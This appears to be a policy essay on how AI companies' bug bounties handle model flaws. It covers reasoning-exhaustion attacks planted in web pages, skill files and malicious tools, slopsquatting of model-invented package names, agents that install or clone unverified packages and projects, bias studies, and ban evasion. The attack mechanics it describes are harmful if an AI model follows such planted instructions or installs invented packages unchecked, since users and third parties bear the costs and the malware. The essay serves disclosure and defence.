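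The effect on coding agents was smaller in two of three cases. When the researchers planted the problem in a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a type of task, reasoning increased 4.3 times in Codex, 2.8 times in Claude Code and 12.7 times in OpenCode. Claude Code's other output also rose from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, so its reasoning figure understates the extra computation. The paper's abstract gives a maximum increase of 17 times, which does not match its results table. The finished programs still passed every test.

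Newer models do not seem to be more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

### Tools that keep an agent working

An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools can make the agent repeat a step that uses a lot of computing. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tools to report that only one segment of the job was complete. To continue, the agent had to call the tool again and include a long list of useless values. The tool returned the real result after the last segment.

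In the worst case, the attack made Mistral Large use 57,255 output tokens on a task that normally took 87, or 658 times as many. Agents still completed most tasks. With Llama 3.3 on one set of tasks, the attack worked and the answer was still correct 96.2% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the processor memory that holds conversations in progress, which leaves less room for other users.

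Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, on simple tasks that needed one tool. Zhang and colleagues cite a more realistic test of an agent called OpenClaw, in which a malicious skill multiplied token use by six or seven. The attacks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the lower figure, from OpenClaw, is probably a better guide to what a customer would see.

Zhang and colleagues report an even larger ratio of 14,293 from their own 243 runs. They divide all the input processed in a session by the input to its first call, so the harmless ten-call session described earlier already scores 100. Their dollar figures are easier to interpret. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, which is 136 times the $0.025 cost of the most expensive ordinary session.

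Both studies assume the user has connected a malicious or compromised tool. A vendor could therefore respond as Anthropic did in the Claude Desktop Extensions dispute, when it compared such tools to any other software a user installs. That response doesn't apply to a puzzle on a web page, because the user may never have chosen to trust the page's author.

The delay these prompts cause can also matter more than the money they cost. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies robots that read text in their surroundings. The text that slowed the robots most combined a calculation, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a required format. Arbitrary text did not reliably slow them down.

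### Why programs exclude denial of service

Anthropic and Meta exclude all denial-of-service attacks from their bounties. Microsoft's Copilot rules, last revised on October 20, 2026, list them among the reports that typically earn no reward.

The older reason for this exclusion is that researchers can't prove a flood of traffic would take a service down without taking it down. Anthropic forbids researchers from disrupting its systems or using tools that "generate substantial amounts of traffic", and OpenAI also forbids disruption. The company would also learn little from such a report, because almost any service fails under enough traffic.

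This reason is much weaker for a single request. A researcher can put a puzzle on their own web page, ask their own assistant about it and read the token count on their own bill. The company's other customers would not notice 10,000 extra tokens. But to show that the attack could take down the whole service, the researcher would have to repeat it on a scale the rules forbid. Companies could solve this by accepting the measured increase and using their own capacity figures to estimate the effect on the whole service.

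A better argument for the exclusion is that a legitimate request may also need a lot of computation. People use reasoning models for hard problems, and a planted puzzle can look like one. Kumar and colleagues tried three commercial and open-source detectors, and none flagged the attack.

But a company can limit the damage without recognizing the puzzle, for example by capping what a session may spend. A fixed cap can also block legitimate tasks. When Zhang and colleagues set a limit of $0.10, an agent completed only 13 of 24 legitimate tasks, compared with 22 when they released more money as the agent made progress. Spending controls are conventional software around the model, so the fixability argument is a weak reason to reject these reports.

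Microsoft's other documents suggest that it may still fix or reward some denial-of-service reports despite its Copilot exclusion. Its classification for online services allows it to fix some denial-of-service flaws case by case if the attacker needs few resources, and a planted puzzle fits that description well. The classification also rates taking down a server through unsafe handling of incoming data objects as Moderate. The Copilot bounty offers up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws of that type, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the reward table or the exclusion applies. A report that falls outside the Copilot program may still earn an award under Microsoft's Standard Award Policy.

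OpenAI's position is harder to establish. Its ban on disruption restricts how researchers test but does not by itself exclude a report about a request that uses a lot of computing capacity. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws it reports in other organizations' software, gives denial of service as an example of a security impact.

Google's 2025 program is the most favorable to researchers. SecurityWeek reported that it covers attacks that cause persistent denial of service. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* notes that Google labels its eight categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, and denial of service is probably one of the abuse categories.

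### Who pays for the extra work

Whether a prompt that exhausts computing capacity counts as a vulnerability should depend on who it harms. Most of the rulings below are inferences from the programs' wording.

| Outcome | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use up their own quota | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| The vendor bears the cost | Neither | Unclear, possibly abuse | Neither | Probably neither | Abuse if the attacker bypasses automation controls |
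| Another customer's bill grows | Probably neither | Unclear | Probably neither | Security, but probably unpaid | Unclear |
| Another user's assistant stays broken | Probably neither | Probably abuse, and in scope | Probably neither | Security, but probably unpaid | Unclear |
| A user bypasses usage limits | Unclear, possibly security | Probably abuse, and in scope | Unclear | Unclear | Security or abuse |

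People who fill their own chat with Sudokus until they reach their limit harm nobody else, so the report fails the victim test.

If the same person has a free account or a flat subscription, the vendor bears the cost. Google has defined an abuse risk as a feature that can cause unexpected damage to "a user or platform", which seems to cover this. But its AI program requires persistent denial of service, and a higher electricity bill does not qualify. As with distillation, OpenAI would pay for a way around its controls on automated use, but it does not list the extra computing itself.

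The case for paying a bounty is strongest when an outsider increases another customer's bill. Suppose a small company's support chatbot reads a page containing the planted problem 1,000 times a day. At the prices used above, the attack would cost the company about $2,800 a day. Zhang and colleagues call this "denial of wallet". A researcher could argue that the usual exclusion doesn't apply because the chatbot is still available, but Anthropic could then treat the long reasoning as an issue with the model's response. OpenAI's safety bounty covers hijacked agents that perform a "harmful action", and it is unclear whether needless reasoning counts as one. It should count if the researcher demonstrates a substantial cost, because an outsider wrote the text, somebody else pays for the reasoning, and a spending limit would reduce the harm.

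An attacker can keep an assistant broken by, for example, getting it to remember an instruction to solve a long puzzle before every reply. Google's program seems to cover this under both persistent denial of service and persistent manipulation of the victim's AI environment. A single crash would probably not qualify. Microsoft's classification for online services gives a rating of Low to a comparable web flaw that the user can fix by refreshing the page.

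Bypassing a usage limit differs from exhausting capacity because the attacker wants the service to keep working. A trick that gives a free user unlimited messages could fit OpenAI's security bounty, as access beyond the user's permissions, or its safety bounty, as a way around account restrictions. Google's program includes unauthorized use of server-side features, according to SecurityWeek.

Anthropic excludes rate-limiting flaws only on "non-authenticated endpoints", the parts of its service that people can reach without logging in, so a researcher who gets past the limit on a paid account could argue that the flaw is eligible. Microsoft rates access-control flaws by how sensitive the exposed data is, which gives reviewers little help when a user gets extra answers but sees nobody else's data. Meta requires a security or privacy risk, and lost subscription revenue is not clearly either.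 This is probably the easiest of the five problems to fix, because the company's server can count a user's requests regardless of what the model writes.

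## Invented package names that attackers can register

A false answer from a chatbot usually gives an attacker nothing to use, but invented software packages are an exception. A package is ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own. If a coding model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish one under that name, and the next person who follows the recommendation will install the attacker's code.

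### From an invented name to running code

Python programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use one called npm. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*).

An attacker asks popular models many programming questions and checks which recommended packages are missing from the registry. The attacker then publishes malware under one of those names. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same recommendation and installs the package. Installation can run the package's code, so the developer may not have to do anything else. The attacker never contacts the developer or the AI company.

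Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* shows the first half of this chain. Some generated code failed with an error, and ChatGPT suggested installing a missing package to fix it, but the installation also failed because nobody had registered the name.

The term "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025, according to *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). Seth Larson suggested it during a conversation about registry logs. These logs record requests for packages that don't exist, so they could show which invented names would be most valuable to an attacker.

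### How often models invent packages

The largest early study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It used 16 models to write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

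The researchers collected package names by reading the installation commands in the code, asking the model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages the original task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of every package on the registry in January 2024. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445 (19.7%) were invented, including 205,474 different names.

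An attacker needs a name that the model will produce again. Spracklen and colleagues tested how often this happens by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and running each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can find the reliable names by repeating the test. Lists of likely misspellings would be less useful, because only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

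The models in that study are now old. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later checked the package names against the live registries. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small.

| Study | Models | Share of named packages that did not exist |
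|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Three commercial GPT models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | 13 open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five models from late 2025 and early 2026 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python only | 24.7% |

The best models seem to have improved little since 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took names from installation commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. He also tested models without web search, which they might have used to check names.

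More worryingly, Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. In the earlier study, 81% of invented names came from only one model. An attacker who registers a shared name could reach users of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models at once. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160. Some of the names can't be registered, though. PyPI said its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of his list open to registration.

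### What has happened to invented names

Researchers have shown that people and agents install these packages. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security published a harmless package under an invented name, and other people downloaded it and built it into their own code. Aikido, a security company, considers Alibaba lucky that a researcher thought of this before an attacker did.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (January 2026) describes how Eriksen registered an npm package called react-codeshift. A model had apparently invented the name by combining those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written skill files, which people copied without checking it. By the time Eriksen registered the package, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it, and some agents were trying to.

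There is less evidence of criminal use. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and he did not inspect the other 22. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, but this doesn't show that attackers chose them because a model had invented them. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* lists the malicious npm package unused-imports as a case, but describes it as a trap for developers who confuse it with a real package, a kind of mistake people made before they had coding models.

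These figures suggest that the current risk per answer is small. In Churilov's test, 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained an invented package. If 1.1% of those names are later registered, about one answer in several thousand would name a package that someone then registers, and many of those packages may be harmless. The risk could be higher, though, because this estimate treats all invented names as equally common, and an attacker would pick the most common ones.

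Churilov also accidentally published his list of shared names, which stayed public for six months. People registered names on the list no more often than other invented names, but the sample was too small to detect any but a large effect.

### How companies have ruled

Spracklen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four said they would consider the research for future models, which is how companies usually respond to a quality problem.

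The clearest bounty rulings concern a closely related attack. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a user asks an agent to download a popular GitHub project by name. The project's full address includes its owner's account name, which the user rarely gives, so the model may invent one. An attacker can register that account, copy the project into it and add instructions for the agent. In tests with one project, eight combinations of coding tool and attack succeeded in 20% to 65% of attempts. The paper also reports a similar weakness in agents that install skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace.

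They reported this to several companies in 2026.

| Company | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed the report as Informative | Hallucinations, dependency hijacking and other companies' products are all out of scope |
| OpenAI | Out of scope | Model responses earn nothing without a further security impact on a service in scope |
| Google | Filed a bug with the product team | The team would decide whether a fix was necessary |
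| GitHub | No security risk, no reward | Anyone may create a project under an available name |
| Cursor | No bounty | Its program excludes getting the AI to run untrusted instructions |
| xAI | Out of scope | Model issues go to its safety team |
| ClawHub | Agreed that there was a risk and was considering repairs | An attacker would still have to get past its malware checks |

Google may have been more receptive because the researchers attacked one of its own products, Gemini CLI, whereas they carried out the full attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models only inside other companies' agents. If someone reproduced the attack in Claude Code, one of Anthropic's three reasons would no longer apply, but the other two still would.

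Spira and colleagues also planted instructions for the agent to follow, so some of the companies treated the report partly as prompt injection. A malicious package needs no such instructions because its code can run during installation. Cursor's stated reason therefore doesn't apply to a report about such a package, but a program that excludes hallucinations could still reject it.

### Applying the rules to a package report

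Anthropic would probably reject a report about an invented package name as both a hallucination and dependency hijacking. Its policy doesn't define dependency hijacking, but similar attacks are older than coding models. In 2021, Alex Birsan showed that installation software could silently replace a company's internal package with a public one of the same name. A company can reasonably decline to pay for weaknesses in a registry it doesn't run, but here Anthropic's own model chooses the name the attacker registers.

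Google's 2023 criteria excluded false content in a user's own session and gave hallucinations as an example. A researcher who reports an invented package will have seen it in their own session, but the harm happens in someone else's. The same criteria had a better test for reports that an attacker's input makes a model give incorrect output. Google rejected these if there was no "feasible path to Google or user harm". An invented package would pass that test if the model recommends it every time and anyone can register its name.

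Microsoft excludes a different kind of hallucination, in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code provided to it". If Copilot makes up a claim that it deleted a file on its server, no command has run. The researcher hasn't found a way into the server, so Microsoft is right to pay nothing.

A recommendation for an invented package is also false at first, but an attacker can make it true by registering the name. The victim then runs real code, so this exclusion shouldn't apply. Microsoft could still reject the report because it requires a security impact on Copilot itself and excludes flaws based on third parties that don't have one. If a user installs the package on a laptop after Copilot recommends it, the code harms the laptop rather than Copilot.

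### A quality fault or a vulnerability

The package attack passes the victim test, since an attacker profits and somebody else's computer runs the malware. But nobody bypasses an access control, because the attacker is allowed to register an unclaimed name and the developer is allowed to install the package. That doesn't rule out a vulnerability, since Copilot also opened only what the employee was allowed to open in EchoLeak. But in EchoLeak a stranger's text changed what Copilot did, while in the package attack the model invents the name without the attacker's influence, and the attacker only has to predict it.

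The best argument for calling an invented package name a quality fault is that recommending a package that doesn't exist is bad advice, just as recommending an outdated one is. No single patch would fix the problem either, and paying a bounty for each name would be absurd. At $100 each, the names in the 2024 study would have cost over $20 million.

Retraining models and changing how they generate answers have both reduced invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained one open model on answers without invented packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of standard coding problems it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving models information about real packages before they answered reduced the rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) claims to eliminate invented packages by monitoring output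 as the model generates it.

An outside check can look up each name in the registry, but once an attacker registers an invented name, the malicious package passes. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that a list of known good packages would be more effective, but it would need constant updating. Registries can also reserve the names that models invent most often, as ClawHub was considering. They would first need reports of those names, but Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports.

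The argument for calling this a vulnerability is that the attack takes little effort, can be repeated, and ends with malware on a victim's computer. The user often has little chance of noticing. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) gives the example of a 400-line change that works, passes its automated tests and adds one new package. A reviewer would have to look up that package to know anything was wrong.

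### When an agent installs the package

When a chatbot recommends a package, the user installs it and can look it up first. A coding agent may install it without asking. In that case the vendor's software has run code from a package whose name the model invented, and the vendor controls the installation step, where a check would help. If the agent does ask, the vendor can say that the user approved the command, although the user can't tell from the name alone who published the package.

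Spira and colleagues found some evidence that vendors can reduce the problem without changing the model. They compared two versions of Cursor's command-line agent, both using Gemini 3 Flash. The older version rarely searched for a project before downloading it, and it got the address wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. When they asked the newer version to "clone" the project, it searched in 95% of runs and the error rate fell to 5.6%. When they asked it to print the download command instead, it searched in only 10% of runs and was wrong in 90%.

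Searching first affected the outcome, so Spira and colleagues propose changing the agent's download tool to refuse to fetch anything until a search has been run. For packages, the search would have to cover whether the name exists as well as details such as the package's age and how many people use it.

It seems reasonable to treat a bad package recommendation in a chat as a quality fault and collect reports of it through the company's feedback channel. If an agent in its default settings installs a package that neither the user nor the project named, without checking it, the missing check should count as a flaw in the product. A bounty program should pay for that report once, however many invented names would work. OpenAI's safety bounty may already cover this flaw, because it accepts reports of agent actions that cause plausible and material harm.

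Researchers would also need a safe way to prove the flaw. Spracklen and colleagues decided not to publish even empty packages on PyPI, partly because doing so might break the registry's terms. Spira and colleagues registered harmless copies of the real projects and skills, so that anyone who got one by mistake would still have working software. They added the malicious parts only on their own test machines.

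## Where reports outside the security bounty go

A researcher whose report falls outside a bounty can usually submit it through a feedback button, a web form, an email address or, at Microsoft, the security team. A report of bias, for example, can describe real harm to users, but it involves no attacker or stolen data, and none of the five companies' public bounties clearly pays for it.

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a chatbot what to do after an unfair dismissal, changing only the name of the person asking. The chatbot mentions the right to appeal in 80% of 200 conversations with names common in group A, and in 65% of 200 conversations with names common in group B. If the chatbot treated the groups alike, a gap this large would appear less than once in a thousand such tests. But no single answer can show the gap, because the chatbot sometimes leaves out the appeal for both groups.

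### Biased advice at the five companies

The entries on safe harbor are partly inferences from rules that the companies wrote for security research.

| Company | Main channel | Who handles the report | Payment | Safe harbor for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email address for user safety | Staff who monitor the inbox | None mentioned | Probably not covered |
| Google | Feedback button in the product | Safety teams | None from the AI bounty | Unclear |
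| Meta | Feedback channels outside the bounty | Unclear | None from the bounty | Probably not covered |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Security Response Center | Security staff | Probably none | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Web form for model behavior | Research staff | Rare, for academic work | Covered |

Google's feedback button collects details such as the model and context, which helps staff investigate one bad answer. It is less useful for the dismissal study. The researcher could flag all 70 answers to group B that left out the appeal, but without the conversations from group A, where only 40 answers left it out, Google's staff could not tell that 70 was too many.

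Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Google mentioned them when researchers asked how the policy fits with its bounty rules. These exceptions may help someone whose test produces offensive text, but they offer weaker protection than a promise not to sue.

OpenAI directs reports of model issues to a form. People who submit examples through a similar form, OpenAI's *Chat model feedback*, agree that the company may use them for training and evaluations. The dismissal study compares 400 conversations and is already close to a paper, so it might fit better under a less prominent provision of the security bounty rules. That provision says OpenAI may reward academic research on model safety in "very limited cases" and gives an address for submitting papers.

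The researcher could also try the case-by-case rule in OpenAI's safety bounty, which requires direct harm and a discrete remedy. The harm is fairly direct, because someone who never learns about an appeal may lose the chance to get a job back. The remedy requirement is harder to meet, because retraining the model to ignore names is not a discrete step. But if the product was adding the user's name to every prompt, removing the name would be one.

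Even then, the report would probably not qualify. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, an attacker must be able to abuse the issue, and OpenAI will not reward "requests for general product improvements". The biased chatbot case involves no attacker. If OpenAI applies it strictly, the attacker requirement also narrows the program's category for harmful agent actions, which OpenAI's announcement describes without mentioning an attacker.

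Anthropic's bounty policy lists one address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. For inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs, Anthropic asks people to email its user-safety address or use the thumbs-down button. Feedback from the button goes to the Trust and Safety team, according to Anthropic's *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*. Email suits the dismissal study better because the researcher can attach all the conversations.

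According to Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026), Australian users can also complain to the company about harmful material through a separate form, and can refer a matter to the eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator. The commissioner deals with online harms, so biased employment advice may not qualify.

Meta's bounty staff would probably close the report, because Meta treats a software bug that creates no security or privacy risk as invalid. For its Llama 3 models, Meta directs people to a public issue tracker on GitHub for problems with the model and to a form for risky content. The safe harbor in Meta's *Terms & conditions* covers people who "test the security" of its products, a phrase that does not obviously include testing for bias. Researchers can ask first, since Meta invites questions about actions its terms don't address.

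The researcher would generally be freer to publish the dismissal study than a security finding. OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to keep the details of a *vulnerability* confidential until the company agrees to publication. Both exclude a model's answers from their security bounties, so they could not easily apply this rule to a study of biased advice. Google and Meta ask bounty participants for reasonable time before publication, but it is not clear that someone who only presses a feedback button has joined a bounty.

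### Microsoft's content categories

Of the five, only Microsoft's security team lists bias among the problems it may investigate. Its Fairness category includes "reduced quality of service for individuals based on demographic characteristics", which describes the problem in the dismissal study almost exactly.

The categories set different conditions. Fairness depends on the outcome, so an accidental bias can qualify. For elections, Microsoft looks for content that misrepresents or invents information "with the intent of misleading others". A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date by mistake might therefore fall outside the category, even if it causes a voter to miss the election. Weapons information must be hard to find elsewhere to qualify, but self-harm content only has to promote, glorify or encourage self-harm. This makes sense because encouragement can hurt someone even if similar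 text is easy to find.

Microsoft may not investigate a report even if it matches a category. It also considers how the user interacted with the model, and concentrates on finished services rather than experimental ones. Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating, so a researcher cannot tell whether it would handle a moderate security flaw before a biased answer. The researcher might still receive public thanks, since Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* has a heading for AI safety alongside those for online services and catalogued vulnerabilities.

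Child sexual abuse material is on the list too, but the security team cannot accept reports of it. Microsoft asks people to use the reporting features in its products or its Report a Concern page instead. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but in the usual bounty procedure a researcher attaches proof and staff reproduce the problem, and both steps might involve creating or possessing illegal images.

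### Acknowledgment and outcomes

Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. Neither company applies this timeline to ordinary model feedback.

Meta and Google have also published figures on how many bounty reports they paid for or acted on. OpenAI's feedback form and Anthropic's help pages include no comparable figures, so someone deciding whether to spend a week on the dismissal study cannot estimate how likely it is to lead to a fix.

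In *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained that even a comprehensive report would probably get no reply. They proposed automatic responses that would label each report as a duplicate, unclear, inaccurate, someone else's responsibility or already resolved. Another user replied that many model problems have no ready-made fix, and that preventing a model from giving false web links could also stop it from giving real ones.

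A few complaints are not enough to determine how many reports OpenAI uses. OpenAI might add the dismissal questions to an evaluation and improve the next model without ever writing to the researcher. But a problem being hard to fix doesn't justify withholding a short status message. A company could reasonably send one to people who fill in a detailed form, but it couldn't realistically write to everyone who presses a thumbs-down button.

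There is also little public record of model feedback. OpenAI does not assign CVE identifiers to jailbreaks, hallucinations or other issues of model behavior. It generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers either, including some ordinary vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. Another researcher may therefore repeat the dismissal study without knowing that someone has already reported the bias.

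### Evading a ban

OpenAI's safety bounty pays for reports of ban evasion, even though this is neither a break-in nor a problem with what a model says. For example, the model may work as intended for a scammer who returns after a suspension.

Companies rely heavily on bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts from July to December 2025. It does not show how many of those users returned. If only 1% did, that would be 14,500 accounts in six months, and one reliable way around a ban could serve many of them.

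A ban-evasion report looks more like a security report than the dismissal study does. Someone deliberately defeats a control, a reviewer can check whether the method works, and engineers may be able to block it. It is less certain who will be harmed, because that depends on what the banned user does next. OpenAI still pays for these reports, which is sensible because the ban exists to protect the people that user might harm.

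A researcher needs a restricted account to show that the restriction can fail, but OpenAI's announcement does not explain how to get one. Deliberately breaking the rules to get banned would be a poor approach, so OpenAI could provide test accounts that are already restricted.

The other programs are less clear about ban evasion. Google's abuse rewards might cover it. Anthropic's policy does not mention evasion, though the company could accept a flaw in the code that enforces a ban. Meta excludes spam, and spamming is one reason people return with new accounts. It is too early to judge how much OpenAI values these reports. DIGIT found that the safety bounty had rewarded two reports in its first few days, for an average of $500, but did not specify their subjects.

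### Permission to test a model

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that the threat of account bans discourages safety research. The dismissal study would involve hundreds of nearly identical questions under invented names, which a company's monitoring might mistake for abuse. A researcher who lost the account halfway through could not finish the comparison.

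US policy only partly protects researchers. In 2022, the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

HackerOne's 2026 *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* goes beyond the usual promise not to sue. Under it, a participating company exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would interfere with it, though only "on a limited basis", and agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorized work. The exemption should protect a researcher from a deliberate ban, but an automated system could still close the account before any employee knew the questions were for research.

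The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model, a researcher who tests the chatbot may also need the bank's permission.

HackerOne also argues that a company should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. Its *Safe Harbor* recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree and, if they can't, look to established practice. Anthropic and Meta reserve that kind of decision for themselves in their terms. HackerOne's approach protects researchers better, particularly in a bias study, where neither side has decades of customary rules to rely on.

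There is no clear evidence that any of the five companies has adopted the AI safe harbor. Customers have to select it and can then display a badge, whereas HackerOne enables its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs. CyberScoop named none of the five as participants when the framework launched, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer its request for comment.

Of the five, only Anthropic runs its main public bounty on HackerOne. In HackerOne's records from May 2026, the entry for AI safe harbor is blank for both Anthropic's current program and its closed disclosure program, but that does not prove that Anthropic refused. OpenAI, which uses Bugcrowd, already extends its own safe harbor to research on model issues.

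### Rewards from outside the company

Researchers can sometimes earn money for a report that the model's developer would reject. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, which offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails. 0DIN's list includes models or products from all five companies. Mozilla might therefore pay for a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that OpenAI excludes from its public bounties.

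This does not help with the dismissal study, because 0DIN has no category for bias. Its Content Manipulation category, which pays $5,000, covers cases where someone inserts harmful or misleading material into a model's data or output, so it excludes a model that gives worse advice without any interference.

However, in 2021 Twitter held a public contest that paid people for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. That was a much narrower target than a chatbot that answers questions on every subject. An AI company could narrow its own target by using fixed questions, as the closed jailbreak programs do, and by choosing which groups to compare and the smallest gap that counts. It could then pay for the best evidence.

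### One reporting system or several

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for stronger outside reporting of AI flaws, and HackerOne lists it among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbor. A shared system could provide this by accepting reports of security flaws, jailbreaks and biased answers in a common format and sending each report to every company affected.

A single place to send reports would help mainly because models often share weaknesses. If the dismissal study found the same gap in all five companies' chatbots, the researcher would have to report it to each company and meet different requirements each time. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* already asks for separate reports of shared vulnerabilities. A large research group can manage this, but a student might give up after the second form. Companies that build products on these models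 may never learn of the problem.

Anthropic has supported part of this idea in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which argues that model developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. It compares this process to coordinated disclosure in software security, where companies, governments and researchers share information about flaws so they can be fixed safely. If only developers could take part, outsiders would still have to find someone to accept their reports.

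The companies have reasonable arguments for separate channels. OpenAI wants model reports to reach researchers who can use them, and Google wants its bounty to reward security and abuse reports promptly. If complaints about a chatbot's tone entered the same queue as reports of stolen passwords, the urgent ones could wait longer. A shared system that held working jailbreaks for many models would also be an attractive target for attackers.

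These are good reasons to have separate teams, but not necessarily separate places to submit reports. OpenAI's staff already move reports between its two bounties, and Microsoft's security team receives both content issues and vulnerabilities. A shared system could work the same way, sending the dismissal study to a company's model researchers and a report of a hijacked inbox to its security engineers. Reporters could submit the model's name, the date and all the conversations, and the company could request any missing technical details.

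The system would need to share a jailbreak's working prompt only with affected companies. Bias reports usually don't need to be secret, so the system could publish the dismissal study with an identifier and each company's response. Anyone could then repeat the study's 400 conversations when a new model came out.
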